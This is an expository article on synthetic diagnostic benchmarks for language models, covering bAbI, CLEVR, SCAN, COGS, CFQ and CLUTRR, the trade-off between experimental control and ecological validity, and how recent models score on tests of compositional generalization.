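# Synthetic benchmarks for diagnosing language models: experimental control and ecological validity

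## What synthetic diagnostic benchmarks are, and what ecological validity means

A synthetic diagnostic benchmark is a test for language models in which a computer program writes the questions from explicit rules. The program also works out the answers, so the researcher knows them for certain. Because the researcher sets the rules, they can change one thing about the task, such as the number of steps a problem takes, and see how the score changes. Researchers usually use these benchmarks to find out what a model gets wrong and why. The usual objection is that nobody writes the way the program does, so a result may not hold for ordinary language or for the work people give to models.

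A benchmark consists of a task and a way of scoring it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, adds a third part, the phenomenon that the task and score are meant to measure. In GSM8K, the task is to solve school word problems, the score counts exact matches with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can check the task and the scoring, but the claim that school word problems measure reasoning is an interpretation, and people can reasonably disagree with it.

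### Two forerunners

The generator is the program that writes the items. It typically has settings for length, vocabulary, the number of reasoning steps and the number of distractors, which are pieces of information the solver does not need.

An early example is bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) presented in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Their generator simulates a small world, like that of an old text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. One run might produce the commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". A simple grammar turns these into English, using synonyms such as "grabbed" or "took". The generator then adds a question about where the football is and takes the answer from the simulation. The vocabulary is about 150 words.

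Each bAbI task isolates one skill, such as counting, negation or chaining two facts together. Weston and colleagues took the idea from software testing, where a programmer writes a small test for each function so that a failure points to the faulty part. They were reacting to reading tests built from science exams and short stories. A single question in those tests might require common sense, deduction and working out whom a pronoun refers to, so a wrong answer didn't show which of these was missing.

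*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to questions about pictures. Its generator scatters cubes, spheres and cylinders across a scene, renders the image and produces questions like "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?" Each question has a short program of elementary operations (filter, relate, count) that computes the answer, so the researchers could sort a model's errors by operation.

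Johnson and colleagues worried that models might behave like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people watching him. A model can correctly answer "What covers the ground?" without using the photograph, because people mostly ask that question about snowy scenes. A shortcut is a pattern like this one, which lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Johnson and colleagues checked for shortcuts by scoring a baseline that was given only the type of question, not the picture. It scored about 50% on questions about size and 12.5% on questions about colour, as expected from guessing among two sizes and eight colours.

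Both benchmarks are diagnostic, meaning their makers wanted to find the cause of a failure, whereas a leaderboard ranks systems by overall score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, see some value in leaderboards. Changes that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too, and a shared measure has kept universities and companies working toward the same goals. But an overall score doesn't show why a system succeeds or fails, and a top score on a diagnostic test doesn't necessarily show that a system is useful outside the test. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-built system with the rules of the CLEVR world written into it might do well on CLEVR and be useless anywhere else, and they wanted researchers to use CLEVR alongside other datasets.

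### Random splits and splits that withhold something

Researchers divide a dataset into one part for training a model and another for testing it, and this division is called the split. A random split assigns items to the two parts by chance, often with 80% for training, so the test items closely resemble the training items. Random splits were the normal practice for decades, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*.

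A random split can be a surprisingly easy test. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) studied systems that translate English questions into SQL, a database query language. They built a deliberately limited system that could only reuse query templates from its training data and fill in the names. It was competitive with earlier work on several datasets with the standard split, even though it could never produce a new kind of query.

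The alternative is to withhold certain kinds of combination from training. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes a version of CLEVR that uses different pairings of colour and shape in training and in testing. A model might see blue cubes and red cylinders in training, then be tested on red cubes and blue cylinders. Handling new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization, and much of the early work on synthetic benchmarks was about it.

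Withholding works only if the researcher controls what the model learns from. Researchers mostly lose that control with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large body of text before the test. If that text includes much of the web, they can't be sure that a particular phrase was withheld. Hupkes and colleagues found that many studies simply assume the test differs from the training data, in some cases because the model's developers never published that data.

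### From artificial to natural

Benchmarks range from wholly artificial to wholly natural. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a benchmark at the artificial end in which a model translates commands into actions. Given "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the model should turn left twice, jump, and walk three times.

CLUTRR, by Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), is semi-synthetic, meaning that a program generates the logical structure while people supply some or all of the wording. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and then phones his brother, Boyd, who takes his own son, Jim, to a baseball game. The model has to say how Brett and Jim are related, and the correct answer is that Brett is Jim's grandfather. The generator chose the family relationships and assembled the story from sentences that paid crowd workers had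 written.

Benchmarks closer to the natural end use questions that people wrote, and researchers control only how those questions are split between training and test data. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues give the example of a system whose training data include one question about which courses Professor Smith teaches and another about which courses meet on Fridays. The system should be able to answer "What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays?", and researchers can arrange the split to test whether it can.

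Prompts that look realistic can still differ from what real users write. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding assistants, gives "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." as a typical request from a programmer. Of 718 real requests, 88% were about this sparse, compared with 7% of the problem statements in two widely used coding benchmarks, which read more like polished issue reports.

The researcher's control decreases along this range. Hupkes and colleagues describe it in terms of two choices, what the data contain and how to divide them. Researchers make both choices when they generate the data, but only the second when they deliberately split a natural collection. They make neither when they use data sets that already differ naturally. *WildBench* (2024) draws its 1,024 tasks from real conversations between users and chatbots. A researcher can select among such tasks, but can't get the same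 request with one more step added.

Most benchmarks are far from the natural end. Bean and colleagues found that 40.7% of the benchmarks they reviewed used constructed tasks at least in part, and under 10% used complete real-world tasks. "Constructed" is broader than "synthetic" because it also includes, for example, fictional conversations that test whether a model can track what each speaker believes.

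### What control buys

Controllability is the ability to change one property of a task while holding the others fixed. *QMFOL* (2026), a generator of logic problems, lets the researcher set the number of distractors to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. If accuracy falls as that number rises and nothing else has changed, the distractors caused the drop. Natural texts also vary in how many distractors they contain, but they will differ in subject, author and vocabulary too, and it is hard to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the distractors.

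Another advantage of synthetic benchmarks is that their answers are known. Human annotators make mistakes. In one flight-booking dataset, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had to repair 30 queries just because they mixed AND and OR ambiguously. A generator can have bugs, but once its rules are correct, every answer it produces is correct too.

A generator can also produce new items without limit, which matters because of contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. *InfoSynth* (2026) cites a study in which models lost up to 8% in accuracy on newly written problems of about the same difficulty as GSM8K's. Keeping problems secret only delays contamination. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that even FrontierMath's unpublished problems, written by expert mathematicians, may still enter training data over time. A researcher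 with a generator can run it again to replace contaminated items.

This protection is partial. A published file of synthetic items can leak into training data like any other file, and *QMFOL* raises this concern about older logic benchmarks. A model trained on plenty of output from the same generator will also have learned its format and quirks, even if every test item is new.

### Three kinds of validity

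Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A "construct", a term from social science, is something that nobody can measure directly. A ruler measures a person's height, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that mathematical reasoning has no such instrument, only indicators. The results of tests of the same ability should therefore broadly agree with each other, and agree less with the results of tests of different abilities.

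External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Ecological validity is a special case, the degree to which a finding holds in naturally occurring situations. Both terms come from psychology, and de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) applied them to language software in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. A failure that occurs in five artificial languages has some external validity, but it might never occur in natural text such as a customer's email.

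One of the bAbI tasks shows how a test can have construct validity without ecological validity. The model reads that the office is north of the bedroom and the bedroom is north of the bathroom. It then answers two questions, "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" The questions use the same words but have different answers, so a model that ignores word order can't get both right. This makes the task a very clean measure of sensitivity to word order. But people rarely describe a building like that, and the score doesn't show whether the model can follow a rambling message in which word order is one clue among many.

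Calling the same task "reading comprehension" would also remove most of its construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that validity is a property of claims rather than tests, and that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence of human-level reasoning in general.

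Tests about real subjects can have low ecological validity too. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people ask chatbots. The benchmarks tended to ask for scientific facts, while users wanted structured explanations and knowledge they could apply.

### Four claims that a synthetic result may support

Researchers use results from synthetic benchmarks to support four different claims, which are easy to confuse. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the later sections discuss them.

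The easiest claim to support is that a failure exists. This requires a set of items that have correct answers and that a careful person could solve, and a model that reliably gets them wrong. The items can be arbitrarily strange.

A low score doesn't show what caused the failure. To find the cause, the researcher has to vary the suspected property and rule out the test itself as the explanation. This kind of controlled comparison should be the main strength of synthetic tests. Bean and colleagues note that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which a model can get wrong even if it has the ability being tested. Even a well-established cause may operate only under the conditions of the experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about trials of people working with AI, where showing that AI access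 made a difference in one study doesn't show that it would in another setting.

People who claim that one model is better than another usually mean that it is better at a general skill, such as reasoning, rather than at a particular puzzle. They therefore need evidence that other benchmarks rank the models in a similar order. Concurrence measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same set of modelling approaches, expressed as a correlation. The gap between the models also has to exceed the noise, but only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

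The most ambitious claim is about how a model will perform in real use, and supporting it requires measuring real use. More synthetic items won't help much. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that success on a legal benchmark is equally consistent with "general legal reasoning" and with "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources", and that more items written under the same narrow rule may never distinguish the two. Researchers also can't simply combine a good benchmark study and a good workplace study into a single argument, because the studies may concern different systems, tasks or outcomes. Reynolds cites vendors of legal research software who advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

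## The case for control: SCAN and tests of recombination

When a system correctly translates a sentence that nobody has written before, it may have worked out the meaning from the words and the grammar, or it may have relied on thousands of similar sentences in its training data. The score is the same either way, and with natural text nobody can list everything the system has already seen. People who put control first therefore argue that researchers who want to know whether a model can recombine familiar parts have to build the language themselves, so that they know every part, every rule and every combination the model met in training.

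Lake and Baroni built SCAN to test whether neural networks can recombine familiar parts in new ways. They noted that most sentences occur only once, even in a very large collection of text, so networks that translate well must generalize somehow. But they also noted that these networks need far more examples than people do. Someone who learns the made-up verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice" or "sing and dax".

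In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts and follow the same rules. Neural networks learn statistical associations, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that nothing in the design of a purely associative network guarantees this ability. They never said that no network could behave systematically, as Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. So one network that passes a test doesn't refute their argument.

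### How SCAN works

SCAN is a toy language of 13 words: four verbs (walk, look, run, jump), "turn", two directions, and six words that modify or join phrases (opposite, around, twice, thrice, and, after). The model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, drawn from a set of six (WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN, RTURN). An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence matches the target.

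Every word has a fixed effect. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump around left" means do that four times, which completes a full circle. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a phrase, "and" joins two phrases in the order given, and "after" means the second phrase is carried out first.

The command "jump around left after jump twice" therefore works out like this:

1. "After" joins two phrases and puts the second one first, so the sequence starts with "jump twice".
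2. "Jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP.
3. "Jump around left" gives LTURN JUMP, four times over.
4. The full answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

A learner who knows what "after", "twice" and "around left" do to other verbs needs only the meaning of "jump" to get this right.

SCAN's command language is finite, and its size can be calculated from the grammar set out in *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018). There are 34 basic phrases like "jump around left". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or a pair of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102 × 102, or 20,910 commands, none of them ambiguous.

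### The original experiments

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, then the standard design for machine translation. These networks read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 configurations five times from scratch, so the SCAN commands in the training set were the networks' only source of English.

When the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best configuration got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave 93% accuracy, but 2% gave 54%, and 1%, about 210 commands, gave roughly 5%.

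This result is less impressive than it looks, because even in the 2% condition, every phrase in the test commands had also occurred in training, eight times on average. The networks mostly had to combine familiar phrases into new pairs. Lake and Baroni still counted this as a real success, and they used the other experiments to find its limits.

One of these tested generalization to longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni trained the networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. The best network averaged 20.8% accuracy. To check whether it was merely stopping too early, Lake and Baroni prevented it from ending its output before the correct length. Accuracy rose to 60.2%, so early stopping explained a large part of the failure, but not all of it. Even with this help, accuracy fell from about 96% on sequences of 24 actions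 to 23% on sequences of 48.

The length split, however, changes two things at once, which is a flaw in a benchmark whose main attraction is that the researcher can change one thing at a time. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions on its own, so the training set can't contain any phrase of that type. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) estimates that about 80% of the test commands include such a phrase. The networks therefore had to produce longer answers and handle an unfamiliar kind of phrase, and the score doesn't separate the two.

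In the experiment closest to the "dax" example, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with the full range of commands for the other verbs. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best network got 1.2% right. When Lake and Baroni withheld "turn left" in the same way, the best network got 90.3% right.

The gap probably arises because many training commands, such as "walk left" and "run around left", produce the action LTURN. The networks could learn how LTURN behaves without seeing "turn left" in a longer command, whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the networks' internal representations of different commands. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", out of a possible 1. The closest command to "jump" scored 0.15, so the network hadn't grouped "jump" with the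 other verbs.

Even the success with "turn left" was strange, because it's hard to imagine a person making the errors that remained. In one typical run, the network made 45 errors, all on joined commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

A network that has seen "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that it is a verb like "walk", and Lake and Baroni conceded that the setup might be too opaque. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy reached only 38.3% with eight of these commands and 88.4% with 32. They concluded that missing evidence wasn't the whole explanation, since a learner with a rule would need only one or two examples to get everything right. Bastings and colleagues used a better training procedure, and their network's accuracy rose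 from 12.5% to 58.2% with one added command and to 99.6% with 32. The improvement was still gradual, unlike that of a learner with a rule, but the networks needed far fewer examples than the original results suggested.

### "I am daxy"

To show that the problem wasn't peculiar to SCAN, Lake and Baroni ran a small translation experiment. They trained a network on 10,000 short English–French sentence pairs that began with phrases like "I am" and "he is". They added 1,000 copies of one new pair, "I am daxy" and "je suis daxiste", then tested the network on eight other sentences, such as "you are not daxy" and "he is very daxy". It translated one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when the word was "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in the training data.

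Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different recurrent network, trained it on small batches of sentences, and stopped training at the point where it did best on a separate validation set. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. In the other direction, from French to English, the network's accuracy was 54.2%.

These percentages come from only eight sentences, each tested in three training runs. That makes 24 attempts, so 70.8% is 17 correct translations, all involving the same invented word. But a result that changes this much with the choice of network and training routine is weak evidence about neural networks in general. The SCAN failures held up better in the same re-run, where the best scores were 12.5% on "jump" without added commands and 18.1% on the length split.

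### COGS: more of English

SCAN has no nouns, passives or subordinate clauses. Kim and Linzen (2020) thought it unclear whether progress on such a language would carry over to a natural one, so they built *COGS* to be closer to natural language while keeping experimental control. They generate English sentences from a grammar, and the model has to translate each one into a logical formula that represents who did what. The formula for "A cat smiled" means that there is a cat and a smiling event, and that the cat is the one smiling. Kim and Linzen estimate that the sentence types in their grammar account for 70–80% of naturally occurring English sentences.

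The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and a separate test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. Some gaps concern a word. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the model has to interpret it as an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other gaps concern sentence structure. In training, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", while the test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject.

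Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a Transformer, the design behind current language models. All three scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on. On sentences that fell into gaps in the training data, their average scores ranged from 16% to 35%, and the same network's score could vary widely with the random seed used in training.

The average obscures a large difference between word gaps and structural gaps. The networks handled a fair share of the word gaps, and the Transformer correctly interpreted nearly every passive sentence whose verb it had seen only in the active. On the structural gaps, they scored at or near zero. Giving them 100 examples of each new word instead of one improved their results on the word gaps, but this remedy doesn't apply to the structural gaps. SCAN's "jump" test is a word gap, so a method that fixes it may not help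 with the structural gaps, which are harder.

One group of structural gaps involves nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". The training sentences go two levels deep, and the test sentences go from three to twelve. Most people could not follow twelve levels, so a low average could mean that the test is unreasonably hard. Kim and Linzen checked this by scoring levels three to five separately, since people can understand and do write sentences that deep. Accuracy on those levels was between 0% and 3%.

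### CFQ: measuring how new a combination is

Lake and Baroni chose their splits by intuition, and the splits can rank the same networks differently. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) collects results in which a standard Transformer scored 53% and a modified version 30% when researchers withheld "around right". When they withheld "opposite right", the standard version scored 3% and the modified one 12%. These results make it hard to tell which network is better at recombination.

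Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a more principled way to divide data into training and test sets in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the basic parts of an example atoms and the combinations of those parts compounds. Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and must then answer "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The words and question types are familiar, and only their combination is new. A good test of recombination should keep the atoms as similar as possible between the two sets and make the compounds as different as possible.

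To put a number on this, they compare how often each atom or compound occurs in the two sets. If *p* is the share of a compound in training and *q* its share in the test, the divergence is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

where the sum runs over all the compounds. Two identical sets have a divergence of 0, and two sets with nothing in common have a divergence of 1. The exponent α determines how much the exact proportions matter. Keysers and colleagues set it to 0.5 for atoms, which they want to match closely. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that what matters most is whether a compound occurs in training at all.

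For example, suppose a dataset has only two compounds, A and B, and the test set is 10% A and 90% B. If the training set is 90% A and 10% B, the compound divergence is only about 0.15, because B still appears in training. If the training set contains no B, the divergence rises to about 0.87.

This calculation requires knowing which rules produced each example, which is easy with a generator and very hard with sentences that people wrote. Keysers and colleagues therefore generated a new dataset, CFQ, with 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. The model has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a public database of facts. CFQ uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. An algorithm assigns questions to training or test one at a time to maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting splits, called maximum compound divergence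 splits, reach a compound divergence of about 0.7 on CFQ.

Three types of network, including a Transformer, scored 97–99% on a random split of CFQ and 15–19% on the maximum divergence splits. On SCAN, the same method lowered their accuracy from nearly 100% to 1–6%. Across many CFQ splits between these extremes, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11–22%. This is probably the measure's most useful result, because length had been the obvious explanation.

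Compound divergence can also be used to identify weak tests. One common approach is to split the data so that no query pattern appears in both training and test sets. On CFQ, that split has a compound divergence of 0.008, barely different from that of a random split.

Kim and Linzen reasonably objected that the algorithm optimizes a number, so the resulting split may not correspond to any difference that a linguist would recognize. When a model fails on COGS, a researcher can say that it has trouble with, for example, modified subjects. After a failure on a maximum divergence split, the researcher has to examine the errors to find out which unfamiliar combinations mattered.

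### Where the scores stand now

SCAN prompted a wave of specialised methods. Many of them handle the meaning of a verb separately from the structure of a command, so that any verb can slot into "X twice". One such method, CGPS, scores 98.8% on "jump". Lake and Baroni had warned that such special tricks might solve SCAN without helping elsewhere, and for CGPS they were right. Furrer and colleagues found that CGPS got only 2% on the maximum divergence splits of SCAN, within the range of ordinary networks, and 7.1% on those of CFQ, where all the ordinary networks did better.

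A few methods score 100% even on the length split. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), a network infers an explicit grammar from example commands, and that grammar then translates new ones. But its designers trained it on grammars that closely resemble SCAN's, and constructing those requires some knowledge of the answer. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) criticize the near-perfect methods for needing either extra training data or drastic redesigns that nobody has shown to work at scale. Their own method gives an unmodified Transformer templates extracted automatically from the training commands, and it reaches 47.8% on "jump".

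Pretraining is almost enough to solve "jump". Furrer and colleagues took T5, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further on SCAN. Most versions scored above 98% on "jump". The researchers suspect that pretraining puts similar words close together, which Lake and Baroni's network had failed to do with "jump". But pretraining also means the word is no longer new to the model. On the length split, the largest T5 scored only 2%.

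Prompting gave a very different result. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) put instructions and examples into the prompt of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, without further training. The model first broke a long command into shorter ones, then solved them in order, building each answer on the previous ones. It scored 99.7% on the length split, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning but doesn't get the examples of breaking commands down.

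This solves SCAN, but in an easier form than the original. Zhou and colleagues chose 14 examples that covered the meaning of every SCAN word, and eight more that showed how to break a command into parts. The model also wrote "LOOK" * 2 instead of LOOK LOOK, and a script expanded the result, so it rarely had to produce a long sequence. Lake and Baroni's networks had to discover the rules from raw pairs of commands and actions, whereas the prompted model was given the rules and had to apply them reliably. Applying given rules is the more useful ability for many practical purposes, and the 16.2% shows that it wasn't automatic. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) extended the method to COGS and CFQ, where it remained competitive with earlier approaches while drawing its examples from less than 0.1% of the training data.

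The most recent broad comparison is Fu and Liu (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They trained two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using supervised training and reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, it writes eight complete answers to each question, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Reinforcement learning did better on every benchmark, usually by a few percentage points.

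| System | SCAN "jump" | SCAN length | COGS | CFQ, maximum divergence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network for each split | 1.2% | 20.8% | – | – | Lake and Baroni |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 1.0% | 0% | 35% | 17.8% | Furrer and colleagues; Kim and Linzen for COGS |
| CGPS (specialised) | 98.8% | 20.3% | – | 7.1% | Furrer and colleagues |
| Largest T5, trained further | 98.3% | 2.0% | – | 40.9% | Furrer and colleagues |
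| code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompting | at least 99% | 99.7% | – | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | – | 11.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% | Fu and Liu |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning with partial credit | – | 23.4% | 82.9% | 83.9% | Fu and Liu |

COGS and CFQ are much easier for pretrained models than they were for networks trained from scratch. SCAN's length split is the exception, since Llama does only about as well on it as a small recurrent network did in 2018.

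Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have taught Llama much new, either. When Fu and Liu gave it ten attempts at each length-split command and counted any success, the supervised version got 23.8% and the best reinforcement-learning version 24.4%. The supervised model could already produce most of those answers but didn't rank them first. On CFQ and on GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, the supervised model's mistakes also contained more of the sequences common in training, which suggests it was relying on familiar patterns.

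A prompted model from 2022 gets 99.7% on the length split, while Fu and Liu's newer models get under 25% despite having thousands of training examples. This is probably because Fu and Liu's models had to write the whole sequence directly, while the prompted model could work in small steps and use a compact notation. If so, the length split now measures how a model gets to its answer at least as much as whether it has learned the rules.

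### What a high score on SCAN is worth

Low scores on SCAN showed that a network could get 99.8% on a random split and still have nothing like a general rule for "twice". High scores are harder to interpret because, as Bastings and colleagues noticed, much of SCAN can be solved by translating the command phrase by phrase, in order. Networks that they modified to have no access to their own previous actions did better on "turn left" than unmodified ones, but did badly when the task was reversed, from actions to commands.

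The most careful study of what such a success means concerns a close relative of SCAN. In 2023 Lake and Baroni, who introduced SCAN, reported that a standard Transformer could learn to recombine systematically if it was trained on a long series of miniature languages, each with its own words and rules. For each new language, the network gets 14 worked examples and then translates further expressions. Willkomm and colleagues retrained the network and it scored 95.2%, so the result itself is sound.

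They then found that 178 of the 200 test languages used a set of rule types that had already occurred together in training, and only one contained a rule type absent from training. A high score therefore mostly meant that the network could fit new words into familiar patterns. When Willkomm and colleagues varied the expressions systematically, accuracy fell from 98.4% for inputs of two symbols to 64.5% for inputs of eight, although training had covered all these lengths. At nine symbols, one more than the training maximum, it was 16.3%. The network could also apply two rules correctly on their own but fail to apply one to the result of the other. On a very simple new type of rule, which just outputs one of its inputs, it scored 0%.

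*COGITAO* (2025) is a generated test in which a model applies transformations, such as shifting or rotating, to objects on a grid. Two larger models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3, did reasonably well on combinations like those in their examples but much worse on new ones. They did better when the prompt called a transformation "rotate90" than when it used a code like "t1". As with T5 and "jump", some of what looks like recombination may come from prior knowledge of the words.

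Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a model uses rules. Benchmark accuracy is the weakest. Correct behaviour under systematic variation is stronger, but it still can't prove the point. They argue that proof would require recovering the rules from the model's internal workings, which nobody has done for these networks.

SCAN-like languages are useful for this work because they are small. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small Transformers from scratch on one, so no test items could have leaked in from pretraining. They measured how well a simple function could compute the network's internal state for "jump twice" from its states for "jump" and "twice". In experiments where they scattered nonsense words through the commands, this measure accounted for 73%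 of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training with a penalty for states that didn't combine this way also improved accuracy, which suggests that the measure captures part of the cause. The measure falls far short of recovering a grammar, and An and Du don't claim that it will work in large pretrained models.

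## The case for control: CLUTRR and reasoning over family relations

SCAN tests whether a model can apply rules in new combinations, but its 13-word vocabulary hardly tests reading. In ordinary text, the facts a reader needs may be spread over several sentences, worded in many ways and mixed with other material. A model that answers a question about such a text wrongly may have misread the facts, or read them correctly and combined them badly. Sinha and colleagues complained, as the bAbI paper had, that most reading tests mix these difficulties together. They also suspected that pretrained models did well on those tests by using the statistics of language rather than by reasoning.

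CLUTRR is designed to separate reading from reasoning. Family relations suit this purpose because a few rules cover them, and researchers had used them to test rule learning since the 1980s. CLUTRR uses 22 relation words and 16 rules, each of which combines two relations into a third. For example, a child's child is a grandchild.

### How the generator builds a story

The researcher chooses the number of facts in the story, which Sinha and colleagues call *k*. With *k* = 3, the generator might work as follows:

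1. It builds a random family. It decides who marries whom and who their children are, then applies the rules to work out the other relations. Suppose Carl has two daughters, Dana and Eve, and Eve has a son, Finn. The rules add that Carl is Finn's grandfather and Dana is his aunt.
2. It picks a relation at random to ask about, here that Carl is Finn's grandfather.
3. It works backwards to find three facts that imply this relation. Carl is Finn's grandfather because Carl is Eve's father and Eve is Finn's mother. The program then replaces "Carl is Eve's father" with two facts that imply it, "Carl is Dana's father" and "Dana is Eve's sister".
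4. It turns the three facts into a story, using passages that people wrote. The result might be: "Carl drove his daughter Dana to the airport. She was off to see her sister, Eve, who was throwing a party for her son, Finn."

The model receives the story and the names Carl and Finn, and must choose the relation between them from a list. The input includes no written question, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. The names are drawn at random from a list of 300, so they indicate only gender.

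Step 3 assumes that sisters share both parents. If Dana and Eve were half-sisters with the same mother, Carl might not be Eve's father, and the three facts wouldn't show that he was Finn's grandfather. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified kinship to keep the task manageable.

For the wording, Sinha and colleagues paid crowd workers 50 cents to turn a set of facts into a short story without revealing the relation the model would have to infer. Other workers checked the results, and the benchmark uses the 79% that passed. They collected 6,016 paraphrases of sets of one, two or three facts, about 19 for each possible set. Two paraphrases of the same facts share, on average, only a fifth of their combined vocabulary.

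The program builds the longer stories by replacing the names in short passages written by workers and joining the passages together. It does this because the number of possible fact sets grows too quickly with *k*, and because workers struggled to write good long stories. A ten-fact story therefore reads like several unrelated anecdotes about one family.

### What the researcher can withhold or add

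The generator lets a researcher withhold certain wordings, rule combinations or story lengths from training. In the 2019 experiments, Sinha and colleagues kept 20% of the paraphrases for the test. They also withheld 10% of the rule combinations in stories with more than two facts, but none of the two-fact combinations, because a model needs those to learn the individual rules. A model might learn in training that a father's father is a grandfather and that a sister's son is a nephew, but encounter a particular chain of such relations only in the test. They also trained models on stories of two to three or two to four facts and tested them on stories of up to ten.

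The generator can also add distractors, and because it knows the whole family, it can control how they relate to the facts that matter. CLUTRR has three types, shown here as additions to the story about Carl and Finn:

- Supporting facts form a second route between people who are already in the chain. "Carl is married to Rose" and "Rose is Eve's mother" lead from Carl to Eve without going through Dana. The model doesn't need them, but it could use them.
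- Irrelevant facts start from someone in the chain and lead away from it, as in "Carl has a brother, Hugh".
- Disconnected facts concern other people entirely, as in "Ivan is Kate's uncle".

### The 2019 results

Sinha and colleagues compared models that read the stories with a graph attention network, which instead received the facts as a diagram with a point for each person and a labelled link for each stated relation. The text models included recurrent networks and BERT, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers used 5,000 training stories and 100 test stories for each value of *k*, and repeated every experiment ten times with newly generated stories.

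The table gives the share of correct answers for models that trained on stories of two or three facts without distractors.

| Model | No distractors | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT plus a recurrent network | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| BERT | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

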